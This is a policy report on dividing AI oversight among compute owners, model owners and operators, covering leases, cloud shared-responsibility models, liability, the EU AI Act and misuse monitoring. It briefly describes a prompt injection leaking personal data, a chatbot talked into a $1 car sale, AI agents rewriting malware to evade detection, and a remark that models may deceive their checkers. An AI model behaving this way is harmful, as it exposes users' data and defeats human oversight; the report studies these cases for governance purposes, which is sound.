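# Who Should Supervise the Use of AI When Its Owner Does Not Run It

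## Who owns, hosts and runs an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in commercial use has two main parts, and different companies often own them. One is the model, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that the developer fixes during training. The other is the hardware that runs the model, known in the industry as compute, which is usually thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. A bank that offers its customers an AI assistant may own neither part. It may pay one company for the model, and that company may rent its chips from another.

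Overseeing an AI system means monitoring how people use it, judging whether that use is acceptable, and being able to limit or stop it. A company that builds, hosts and runs its own software has that job by default. When different companies own, host and run the system, it is much less clear which should monitor its use, which should be able to stop it, and which should pay for any harm it does. One view puts the main duty on the party that deploys the system, another on the company that owns the model, and a third on the company that owns the machines.

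This report refers to four parties throughout. The compute owner owns the chips or the data centre. Examples include cloud providers such as Amazon and firms that lease out whole clusters (large groups of linked chips). The model owner holds the rights to the model and controls access to it, unless the owner has published the weights for anyone to download. The operator (the "deployer" in EU law) runs the system and decides what it is for. The end user is the person or firm that uses the operator's service. In the example above, the bank is the operator and its customers are the end users.

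The amount of compute that companies rent from one another has grown very quickly. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that also owns the Grok models, took in $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from renting out computing capacity (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*), though the total also includes Grok and the software firm Cursor (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reported a backlog of about $132.5 billion in future revenue at the end of September (CoreWeave, 2026). That figure includes some of the company's own estimates and depends on it delivering the capacity.

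The clearest figure for a tenant comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The value of leases it had signed but not yet begun, mostly for compute and infrastructure, rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Nobody outside the company can state its total compute bill with confidence, and published estimates range from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes this range to Anthropic's redaction of the total and to differences in how the estimates combine firm commitments with possible spending.

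### Five arrangements

In a leased cluster, a company rents a whole data centre, or a large fixed block of chips inside one. The compute owner supplies the building, power, cooling and hardware. The tenant loads its own model, runs it and sells access to it. Anthropic has such a lease with SpaceX for all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic meant to use the capacity mainly to ease the limits on its paying customers. SpaceX is therefore housing a system that the public uses every day.

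The weights sit on the landlord's machines, but the tenant holds them in the sense that matters most, because it put them there and controls who can reach them. Contracts between landlords and tenants specify who owns what. When Google leased about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, it kept ownership of its content, AI models and data, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Secures Multi-Year $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google*. Either side can stop the system in minutes, the tenant by shutting down its software and the landlord by cutting the power or the network. Ending the contract takes much longer. Either party to the Google lease can end it on 90 days' notice, and only after 31 December 2026. A landlord who disconnected a tenant overnight would need some other clause to justify it.

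Rented cloud servers work on a smaller scale. The customer opens an account, picks some machines, copies a model onto them and starts it. The model may be the customer's own or one whose weights another company has published. The cloud provider keeps the hardware running and manages the software that divides it among many customers. The customer decides what the system is used for and can shut the servers down, and the provider can suspend the account. If the customer installed published weights, the model's owner plays no part and may never learn that the system exists.

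A leased cluster differs from rented servers mostly in size and exclusive use, and large contracts make the two harder to tell apart. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates from the amended prospectus that Anthropic's minimum payments total $276.2 billion, owed whether or not it uses the capacity.

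With managed access, the operator never receives the model's weights. Its software sends a request to a server where the model is running and gets an answer back. Many operators buy this service through a cloud provider with which they already have an account. When a firm buys Claude this way, the cloud provider bills the firm, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through cloud providers made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first six months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The operator chooses how to use the model, and the cloud provider can close the operator's account. The model owner can withdraw its model from the cloud provider's catalogue, but it may have to ask the cloud provider to cut off a single operator.

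An operator can also buy managed access directly from the model owner. The technical steps are the same, but the account is now with the model owner, which can limit or close it without asking anyone. The model owner needs machines too, so the service usually runs on one of the arrangements described earlier. Anthropic mentioned the SpaceX capacity when it raised the limits on its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude. A bank customer's question might therefore go to the bank, then to Anthropic, then to a data center in Memphis. The bank has a contract with Anthropic but not with SpaceX, and its customer has no contract with either company.

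An operator that downloads published weights onto its own computers can run the system without the model's owner or a separate host. A hospital might do this to keep patient records inside the building. The hospital then owns the hardware, holds a copy of the weights and decides how the system is used, and no other company can turn it off remotely. The model's owner may have attached conditions to the licence, but it can enforce them only if it learns of a breach, and then probably only by going to court.

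| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who chooses the use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased cluster | The tenant, on the compute owner's machines | The tenant and its customers | The tenant; the compute owner, by disconnecting the site or ending the lease |
| Rented cloud servers | The customer, on the cloud provider's machines | The customer | The customer; the cloud provider, by suspending the account |
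| Managed access through a cloud | The cloud provider or the model owner, depending on the deal | The operator | The operator; the cloud provider; the model owner, by withdrawing the model |
| Direct managed access | The model owner, often on rented machines | The operator | The operator; the model owner; the model owner's own landlord |
| Operator's own machines | The operator | The operator | The operator alone |

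### One company in several roles

The parties in the table are roles, and a large company can fill most of them at once. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, owns shares in it, resells Claude and develops the competing Gemini models. It also rents computing power from SpaceX, and told reporters that it needed "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents (Mint, *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal*). SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and the developer Reflection AI as well, and owns Grok and the social network X (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). Anthropic runs its own chatbot on the model it sells to others. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. It would then be a compute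 owner as well.

Duties are harder to assign by role when one company fills several roles. Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns investors that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. A compute owner that inspects a tenant's work may therefore be inspecting a rival's, and the rival has good reason to object. A compute owner can also have financial reasons either to keep a tenant or to remove it. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026), and a compute owner will hesitate to disconnect a tenant of that size. Yet Mint reports that SpaceX also told investors its leases let it take capacity back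 for its own projects. If SpaceX stopped a tenant on safety grounds, the tenant could reasonably wonder whether it simply wanted the chips.

Sometimes the legal owner of the chips is a company that exists only to own them. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a newly created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion. Such a company probably employs no one who could judge what a workload is for. If lawmakers made the compute owner responsible for oversight, they would have to say whether they mean the legal owner of the chips or the firm that runs the building. Choosing the firm that runs the building seems far more sensible, though the legal owner is easier to find in a register.

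### Contract terms, monitoring and liability

A company that does not run an AI system has three main instruments for influencing how others use it.

Contract terms are the cheapest way for a company to control how customers use its model or machines. Most model owners and cloud providers have a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. The policy works only if its terms are specific enough for both sides to recognise a breach, and if the company learns of the breach and is willing to lose a customer over it. It also binds only those who signed it. In the bank example, SpaceX can influence what the bank does only through its contract with Anthropic, and has to trust Anthropic to pass the terms on.

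Monitoring means collecting evidence of use, through logs, traffic, billing data or checks on content, and acting on it. It requires a signal that distinguishes bad use from ordinary use, and the quality of the signal an owner gets depends heavily on the arrangement. It also requires someone who can interpret the signal. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, make this point about AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Whoever is in charge of an agent can monitor it only if its designers built it so that people can observe and understand what it does. Even then, they note, a model may flatter or deceive the person checking it, and careful human oversight is expensive.

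Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can prevent accidents because a company that expects to pay for them will spend money to avoid them. This works only if the victim can trace the harm to somebody, the law makes that party responsible, and that party has the money to pay. For AI, the law on who is responsible is unsettled. Gabison and Xian explain that US courts treat harm from products and harm from services differently. The maker of a defective product usually has to pay even if it was careful, and a victim can sue any company in the supply chain. A firm that provides a service usually pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, including in supervising those who act for it. It may also have to pay for the wrongs of its employees, though generally not for those of independent contractors, and courts distinguish the two partly by how much control the firm exercised. Software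 has features of both a product and a service.

These instruments depend on one another. A usage policy has little force without monitoring, and a company has little reason to pay for monitoring unless a breach could hurt it. Contracts can also shift liability from one party to another. Gabison and Xian argue that the firms that supply AI agents cannot foresee every use their customers will find, and so cannot put a price on the risk, which is a reason to let the two sides divide it by contract. They add, following the economist Ronald Coase, that legislators and courts first have to settle who is liable when a contract does not assign liability, because until then neither side knows what it is bargaining over.

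### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay for it

Three ideas from the economics of law bear on who should have a duty of oversight. The first is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm with the least expense or effort. If a shop has just mopped its floor, it makes sense to hold the shop responsible, because it can put out a warning sign in a few seconds, while every customer would have to study the floor at every step. Gabison and Xian use the same reasoning to argue for holding the supplier of an AI agent liable for its defects, since the user is badly placed to find a defect and often could not repair it. The argument works well for defects but less well for other harms. If the bank gives its assistant the power to move money when it only needed to read balances, the bank could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone. The least-cost avoider may well be a different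 company for each kind of accident.

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. For example, if a courier with no insurance, an old van and $5,000 in savings causes a crash that does $500,000 of damage, the law can take the van and the savings, and the victim bears the rest. Being judgment-proof also weakens a party's incentive to prevent harm in the first place. If a start-up's AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100,000, so a $50,000 safeguard that removes the risk is well worth buying. But if the start-up has only $1 million, its expected payment is $10,000, which is less than the price of the safeguard. In general, if p is the chance of harm, L the loss and A the company's assets, a company whose assets are smaller than the loss weighs its precautions against p × A, while everybody else would like it to weigh them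 against p × L.

Large companies can have this problem too. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to pay for almost any accident. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys computing capacity years ahead can go bankrupt if it misjudges the growth in demand by a single year. Court cases also take years, and a defendant can pay only with what it has left at the end.

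Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A driver who has paid for full damage cover on a rental car worries less about scraping the kerb. Similarly, an operator whose model owner has promised to pay its legal damages has less reason to check what the system tells its customers. Charging a richer company further up the chain, the obvious remedy when an operator cannot pay damages, may therefore make the operator even less careful. Car rental firms limit the problem by leaving the driver to pay the first few hundred dollars and by inspecting the car when it comes back. A model owner or compute owner that is liable for its customers' accidents can likewise leave them part of the bill or monitor what they do.

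## The view that the operator should supervise

The first argument for the operator is that it decides what the system is for. A model owner sells something that can summarise a contract, answer a customer or draft a threatening letter, and a compute owner sells time on chips that will run almost any program. Neither picks the task. In the bank example, the bank decided to give customers an assistant, chose which records it could read and wrote its instructions. Microsoft tells cloud customers in its lesson *Describe the shared responsibility model* that "you're responsible for how AI is used throughout your organization".

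The operator also knows the setting. An airline in Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot made a promise that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security. Whoever owned the underlying model could hardly have known the policy. CoSAI also mentions a customer who talked a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. It was up to the dealer to set the obvious safeguard, a rule that the chatbot may not agree to prices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that model owners usually have more technical expertise, but the companies that put a model to use understand the context better. It adds that some risks appear only once a company has connected the model to particular tools in a particular place.

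The operator also profits from the AI's use, so it can weigh the gain against the risk. A bank that is liable for its AI assistant's mistakes will ask whether letting the assistant move money saves enough staff time to justify the risk. If a company further up the chain were liable instead, the operator would have less reason to be careful. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier reached a similar conclusion about dangerous products in general, provided that users can pay for the harm they do.

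Supporters of this view also worry that owners who had to approve each use would be making rules for their customers without any public mandate. A large cloud provider's customers include hospitals, newspapers, political campaigns and gambling sites, which disagree about what is acceptable. Some customers would also be the provider's competitors. Supporters think owners should keep the machines secure and the model sound, and otherwise treat every lawful customer alike.

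### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies have long divided their duties in roughly this way, under what they call the shared responsibility model. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Nick Godfrey, a security director at Google Cloud, traces the model to the time when businesses moved onto rented servers and "we needed to be able to draw a line" between the customer's job and the provider's.

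Amazon's cloud division, AWS, draws the line in its *Shared Responsibility Model* between security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, and security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Amazon looks after the buildings, the machines, the network and the software that divides the machines among customers. A customer who rents a virtual server installs the operating system and the applications, keeps them up to date and sets the firewall. Amazon repairs flaws in its own layer, but the customer has to repair flaws in the operating system, even though it runs on Amazon's machine.

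The provider takes on more responsibility when the customer buys a more complete service. With Amazon's storage service, for example, Amazon also runs the operating system, while the customer manages its data and decides who can access it. Some duties always stay with the customer. Google Cloud tells customers that they "always remain responsible for their access policies and data", and Microsoft adds user accounts, devices and settings to the list.

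Microsoft has extended the shared responsibility model to AI by splitting an AI service into three layers. The platform is the AI model and the machines that run it. The application is the software that connects the AI model to a company's data and presents it to users. Usage is what people do with it. If the bank builds its assistant on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft secures the machines, hosts the AI model and runs a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. The bank decides which customer records the assistant can reach, who can log in and how long to keep the logs, and it trains its staff.

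Cloud computing gives the operator view a working precedent, but for a narrower problem. Cloud companies divided security work with their customers so that each side would know which holes it had to close, and the aim was to protect the customer from attackers. AWS's division covers security and compliance tasks but doesn't address cases where the customer is the danger. A fraudster who patches his servers, encrypts his data and trains his staff has met all of the customer's responsibilities.

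The providers are also less neutral than the division implies. Microsoft's filter applies the company's judgment about content on behalf of thousands of operators who could not easily build a filter themselves. Microsoft also recommends that businesses start with its finished AI products, because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. That advice is sensible, but it also suggests that many operators would struggle with the full job.

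CoSAI tries to make the division precise by giving each component of an AI system exactly one accountable party. In its main example, an attacker uses a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model's developer is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting the weakness. The platform provider is accountable for keeping one customer's processes separate from another's, which limits the damage. The application's developer is accountable for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could see and having an incident response plan.

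CoSAI hopes that a list like this will stop the usual round of blame, in which the model's developer blames the settings, the cloud provider blames the tenant and the application team blames the model. It would probably help after an incident. Preventing one is harder, since the leak happened because several controls failed together, and CoSAI warns that "Critical handoffs fail when no one has full-stack oversight." The closest role to this in its scheme is a governance team that assigns accountability across all the layers, which CoSAI places in the organisation that buys and uses the system. The operator therefore has to oversee the whole system, including the layers that other companies run.

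### Liability for users' misuse

A more ambitious version of the argument that owners should stay neutral concerns lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argues that American courts should not hold the developers of advanced models liable in tort for harm that their customers do to others. (A tort is a wrong, such as carelessness, for which the victim can sue for damages.) Ball accepts that a developer should answer for its own conduct. He would let victims sue a company if its model escaped from the company's test environment and began defrauding strangers, but not if a customer used the model to commit the fraud.

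Ball compares AI to the telephone network, the railways and the electricity grid. People who lose money in a telephone scam cannot recover it from the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but no one thinks of suing it over what a customer did with the electricity. Ball reasons that such technologies have so many uses that making their suppliers pay for every misuse would mean making them pay for most of what goes wrong in a society. He thinks legislators deal with those harms better through statutes aimed at particular conduct.

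Ball adds an argument about foreseeability. Courts usually hold a careless company liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. A railway can cause a fairly short list of harms, but a machine that can do any intellectual task could play a part in nearly any harm, so nearly every harm is foreseeable. Ball imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and starts selling it. He writes that if the seller were liable for everything people did with their intelligence, soon no one would sell the water.

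Ball's remaining objections are practical. Victims sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. For someone harmed by a business using Manus, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. Lawsuits are also wasteful. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in American tort cases, against about 85% under the country's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Finally, whichever judge and jury happened to get the first case would set the first real safety rules for AI.

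The foreseeability argument works well against unlimited liability, but less well against liability for a danger the company already knows about. A developer cannot foresee every fraud, but after ten reports of the same scam on its service it can foresee the eleventh. The comparison with utilities is also imperfect, because electricity is the same whatever the customer does with it, whereas a model may write the fraudster's letter itself. Governments also regulate most of these platform industries heavily, as Ball concedes, so their protection from lawsuits came with rules.

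Ball proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. An AI developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit the developer against them once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over misuse by others. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private body withdrew its certificate. If the commission found that a private body had been careless, it could cancel the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. Ball means this to stop companies from crowding into the most lenient body. He would also accept a weaker bargain, such as immunity only for incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

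The collective penalty is clever, but it is hardest to use when it matters most. If most of the industry had joined one lax body, cancelling its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and a commission might well decide against it. The immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, which is the standard in most negligence cases. A developer that let its safeguards slip a month after an audit could lose its certificate, but it would owe the victims nothing unless its conduct amounted to gross negligence. The victims would have to collect from the person who misused the model, and fraudsters often can't pay damages. In exchange, specialists would write the standards before the harm instead of a jury writing them afterwards. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strict the private bodies turn out to be. Ball expects some difficulty keeping them independent, because much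 of the expertise they need is inside the companies they would certify.

Ball wants to protect developers from lawsuits over misuse, but he still expects them to supervise, so he supports the operator view less than he might seem to. He thinks only a developer could take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring use for illicit requests. He also describes an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law held only users responsible, the police would have to pursue each fraud at the taxpayer's expense while the developer had little or no obligation to prevent the next one, which he calls unjust.

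### Providers and deployers in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, assigns separate duties to providers, deployers and companies that supply general-purpose models. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer", the Act's word for the operator, uses the system under its own authority. The Act barely mentions the compute owner. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) explains that a company does not automatically become a provider by selling cloud services or components to others.

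Most of the demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are regulated products, their safety components, and systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, govern its training data, document it, build in logging, make it accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer's duties, set out in Article 26, are lighter and concern how the system is used. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep whatever logs it controls. It also has to make sure the data it feeds in suits the system's purpose, monitor how the system performs, suspend it where necessary, and report the risks it finds.

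In Europe the provider has to do more of the work than the operator, but an operator can become a provider. Under Article 25, an operator takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the bank buys a general assistant to answer questions about opening hours, and a manager then starts using it to score loan applicants. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, though detecting fraud is not. Because the bank has changed the system's purpose, it now has to meet the provider's obligations, even though it has never seen inside the model.

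The EU amended the article in 2026 to ease this problem. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must now cooperate with a company that has become a provider in this way. It must hand over enough technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A careful vendor will presumably put that in every contract. The bank would then have the provider's duties but no right under this article to the vendor's help.

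The bank and its vendor could not avoid this by agreeing that the vendor remains the provider, because the Act assigns roles according to what each company does, and the regulator is not a party to their contract. The two companies can still agree on which of them will do the paperwork and use liability caps and indemnities to decide which of them will ultimately pay. Where a company only puts its own name on a high-risk system, the Act also lets the parties allocate the provider's duties differently by contract.

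The European Commission takes a similar position on vendors who try to avoid the high-risk rules through the way they define their products. Under draft guidelines published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. If those materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable, a disclaimer in the terms of service will not be enough to avoid the classification. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, this point had been unsettled, and it matters a great deal for AI agents, which are designed to do many things.

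The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in June, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025, and some must give information to the firms that build systems on their models. An operator that buys a finished system is further down the supply chain. For the next year or two, what it can demand from its vendor will depend mostly on its contract and its industry's rules.

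### What the operator cannot see

Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers have sometimes pushed the management of risk onto their users. They argue that this works badly when the people responsible lack practical control. The main objection to the operator view is that AI puts most operators in that position, because they cannot supervise a system they do not own.

The situation is common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Okoro and Radeljić cite, 75% of the financial firms that responded were already using AI, and outside companies were involved in about a third of the uses they reported. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) examines what such a firm can and cannot reach, using a hypothetical company that runs a country's interbank payment system. The example illustrates the gaps but is not evidence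 of how often they occur.

The company uses a foreign vendor's model through a managed cloud service. The model sorts disputed transactions, drafts notes for investigators and can use a few internal tools, for instance to look up a case. The national regulator expects the company to validate the model, monitor it, keep it open to audit and hold its board accountable for it. Lim then checks the company's access to four parts of the system.

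| Part of the system | Access | What the company has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Full control of its own cases and transactions | Any view of the data that went into training the model |
| Model | None | The use of the model as a service | The weights, the design, a view of the model's internal workings and any means of repairing it |
| Infrastructure | Partial | A contractual promise about where its data stays | An independent view of the vendor's serving systems, and direct reach under its own country's law |
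| Interaction | Partial | Logs of requests, answers and tool use, if it negotiates and builds them | Records of the model's internal steps |

If a shop complains that the company wrongly froze its payment, good logs let the company find the request, the model's recommendation and any tools the model used. The company can then release the money and apologise, but it may not be able to find out why the model made the recommendation. The fault might be in the company's own instructions, in the training data, or in a recent change the vendor made to the model. The company could test a model thoroughly in March and be running a different one in June. Lim notes that the vendor may update the model it serves, which undermines the validation that the regulator wants.

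This is a serious gap, but it affects some parts of supervision much more than others. To judge whether a use is acceptable, the company has to know what it asked the model to do, what came back and what its staff did with the answer, and all of that passes through its own systems. It could notice that the model was freezing too many payments by comparing the recommendations with how the disputes turned out, and it can stop using the model at any time. Doctors supervise the drugs they prescribe in much the same way. They cannot inspect the factory, but they know the patient, watch for side effects and can end the treatment. But Lim's company cannot find a defect inside the model, or show a regulator that there isn't one. For that it depends on the vendor, as doctors depend on the manufacturer's label and recall notices.

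### What owners would have to hand over

Defenders of the operator view can therefore reply that owners should give the operator what it needs to supervise. The most important are logs of what the system did; documents on how the owner tested the model, where it is weak and when it has changed; audit rights that let the operator or an independent inspector check the owner's claims about itself; and notices when something has gone wrong elsewhere in the chain.

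Industry practice and law already give this a good deal of support. CoSAI expects model developers to publish documentation and disclose vulnerabilities, and platform providers to notify customers of incidents. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and some of its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Okoro and Radeljić expect European banks to ask their AI suppliers for test results, known limitations, logging, notice of changes and cooperation after incidents, because of both the Act and EU rules on outsourcing and the resilience of banks' computer systems.

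Logs are the easiest to get. With managed access, the operator can usually record every request and answer in its own software, and needs only the vendor's permission. Notice of model changes should be nearly as easy, since the vendor only has to say when it has replaced a model. The payments company would then know when it was no longer running the model it had tested. Logs and notice of changes would be enough for a competent operator to supervise most ordinary uses.

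Audits are harder. A model owner has trade secrets to protect and cannot let every customer inspect its weights and training data. It is more workable for one independent auditor to inspect the owner and for all the customers to rely on the report. The cloud industry already does something like this, and AWS gives customers its compliance documents to use in their own checks. Lim suggests that operators could also share the cost of an audit. A shared report will cover the questions that most customers have, but it may not cover the one that the payments company cares about.

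An operator's bargaining power also matters. Lim lists what the payments company would have to negotiate: full logging, notice of new model versions, audit rights or independent attestations, notice of incidents, and access for its regulator. A company that held the weights would not have to negotiate for any of these. A national payment system can probably get most of them if it has several vendors to choose from, and fewer if only one model meets its needs. A dentist who adds a booking assistant to her website will get the standard terms. A right to information also doesn't help an operator that cannot interpret it, a problem Lim treats separately from the legal right.

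Okoro and Radeljić consider what a bank should do if the vendor still refuses. The bank can record the gap, seek a remedy under the contract, limit its use of the system, or formally accept the remaining risk. Only the contractual remedy would get it more information. Of the other options, limiting use is best because it reduces the harm that the bank cannot rule out, and an operator that takes its duty seriously should be prepared to do so. Regulators might reasonably insist on it, since a firm should not let its assistant refuse loan applicants if it cannot explain the refusals.

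A duty to notify operators of incidents is worth little unless the owner monitors its own systems, because it can warn them only about problems it has noticed. Suppose criminals find a way to make a popular model reveal its users' data, and they try it on 300 operators in a week. Each operator sees one strange conversation, while the company that serves the model is far better placed to see all 300. The operators can respond well once they are warned, but someone else has to spot the pattern, so relying on incident notices means accepting that the owner should do some supervising.

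With these rights in place, the operator is a good choice to carry the main duty if it is honest, reasonably competent and able to pay for its mistakes. Banks, hospitals, airlines and government departments mostly fit that description, and most of the accidents discussed so far happened, or would happen, in organisations like these. The rights do not protect against an operator that means harm. Someone who sets up a chatbot to cheat pensioners out of their savings already knows what it is doing, has complete logs and has no use for an incident notice, and he is very unlikely to switch it off.

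## The view that the model owner should supervise

An operator that means harm will not supervise itself, but the company whose model it uses may catch it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers invented a dating agency called Klub Romantis and advertised it to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, banned a cluster of accounts and one customer of its API.

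OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which they used for office work as well as for the fraud. They asked for help with their accounts and their website, and one user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. They also had it write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end.

Managed access helps a model owner notice patterns across accounts. An owner that runs its own servers can see all its customers' requests, though it may see much less when they buy through a cloud provider. If fifty accounts opened in the same week all ask for love letters in Indonesian, only the company that serves all fifty can spot the pattern.

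The model owner can also act on what it finds. It can close an account within minutes, without a court order, wherever the customer is. It can change the model or its filters so that a known trick stops working for every customer within a day, while an operator can repair only its own service. The owner can also spread the cost of fraud investigators over millions of accounts, while a dentist with a booking assistant cannot afford to employ them. For misuse that follows a pattern across many customers, the model owner is probably the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

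### How a model owner supervises today

Supervision starts with the usage policy, because an owner can fairly close an account only for breaking a rule that the customer accepted. OpenAI forbids customers to use its tools' output for fraud or scams, and Anthropic's policy includes rules on cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of malicious hacking, covers 832 accounts, all of which Anthropic had banned for breaking those rules. Fraud, scams and cyberattacks are mostly illegal anyway.

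Nobody could read all the traffic of a service with millions of users, so software does the first check. Programs called classifiers estimate how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as requests for ransomware. Anthropic also uses probes, which search for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity instead of its text.

A classifier would have to be extremely accurate to be used on its own. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to criminals, and a classifier flags 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. It would flag about 5,000 lawful customers along with the 95 criminals, so about 98% of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. An owner that banned everyone flagged would do far more harm than good.

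People therefore have to review at least the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators do this. They get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. They review an account's activity to understand what its user was trying to do and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. They then ban the account, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share them with governments and other companies when relevant.

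An owner also has milder options than a ban. Anthropic blocks some individual requests to its most capable models, such as attempts to develop ransomware or copy stolen data in bulk. A warning makes sense for a careless operator, which may not know that one of its users is breaking the rules, but it makes little sense for a scammer. Even a banned user can come back with a new name and another payment card. When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

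### The 2026 misuse reports

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts dating from March 2025 to March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or likely damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose these accounts because they had enough detail on them, so the figures cannot show how common such misuse is.

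The finding that the usual warning signs were poor guides to risk bears directly on who should supervise. The number of hacking techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score. The most dangerous user, who was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. This user stood out by connecting Claude to a set of hacking tools and letting it carry out most of the attack by itself. An overseer who judged each request separately would probably have missed this, because it is visible only to someone who can follow an account's requests from one step to the next.

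Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams, surveillance, biological misuse and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In one case, an actor whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the code until it went undetected. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A court in Kyiv could hardly have cut off a Russian intelligence service in this way.

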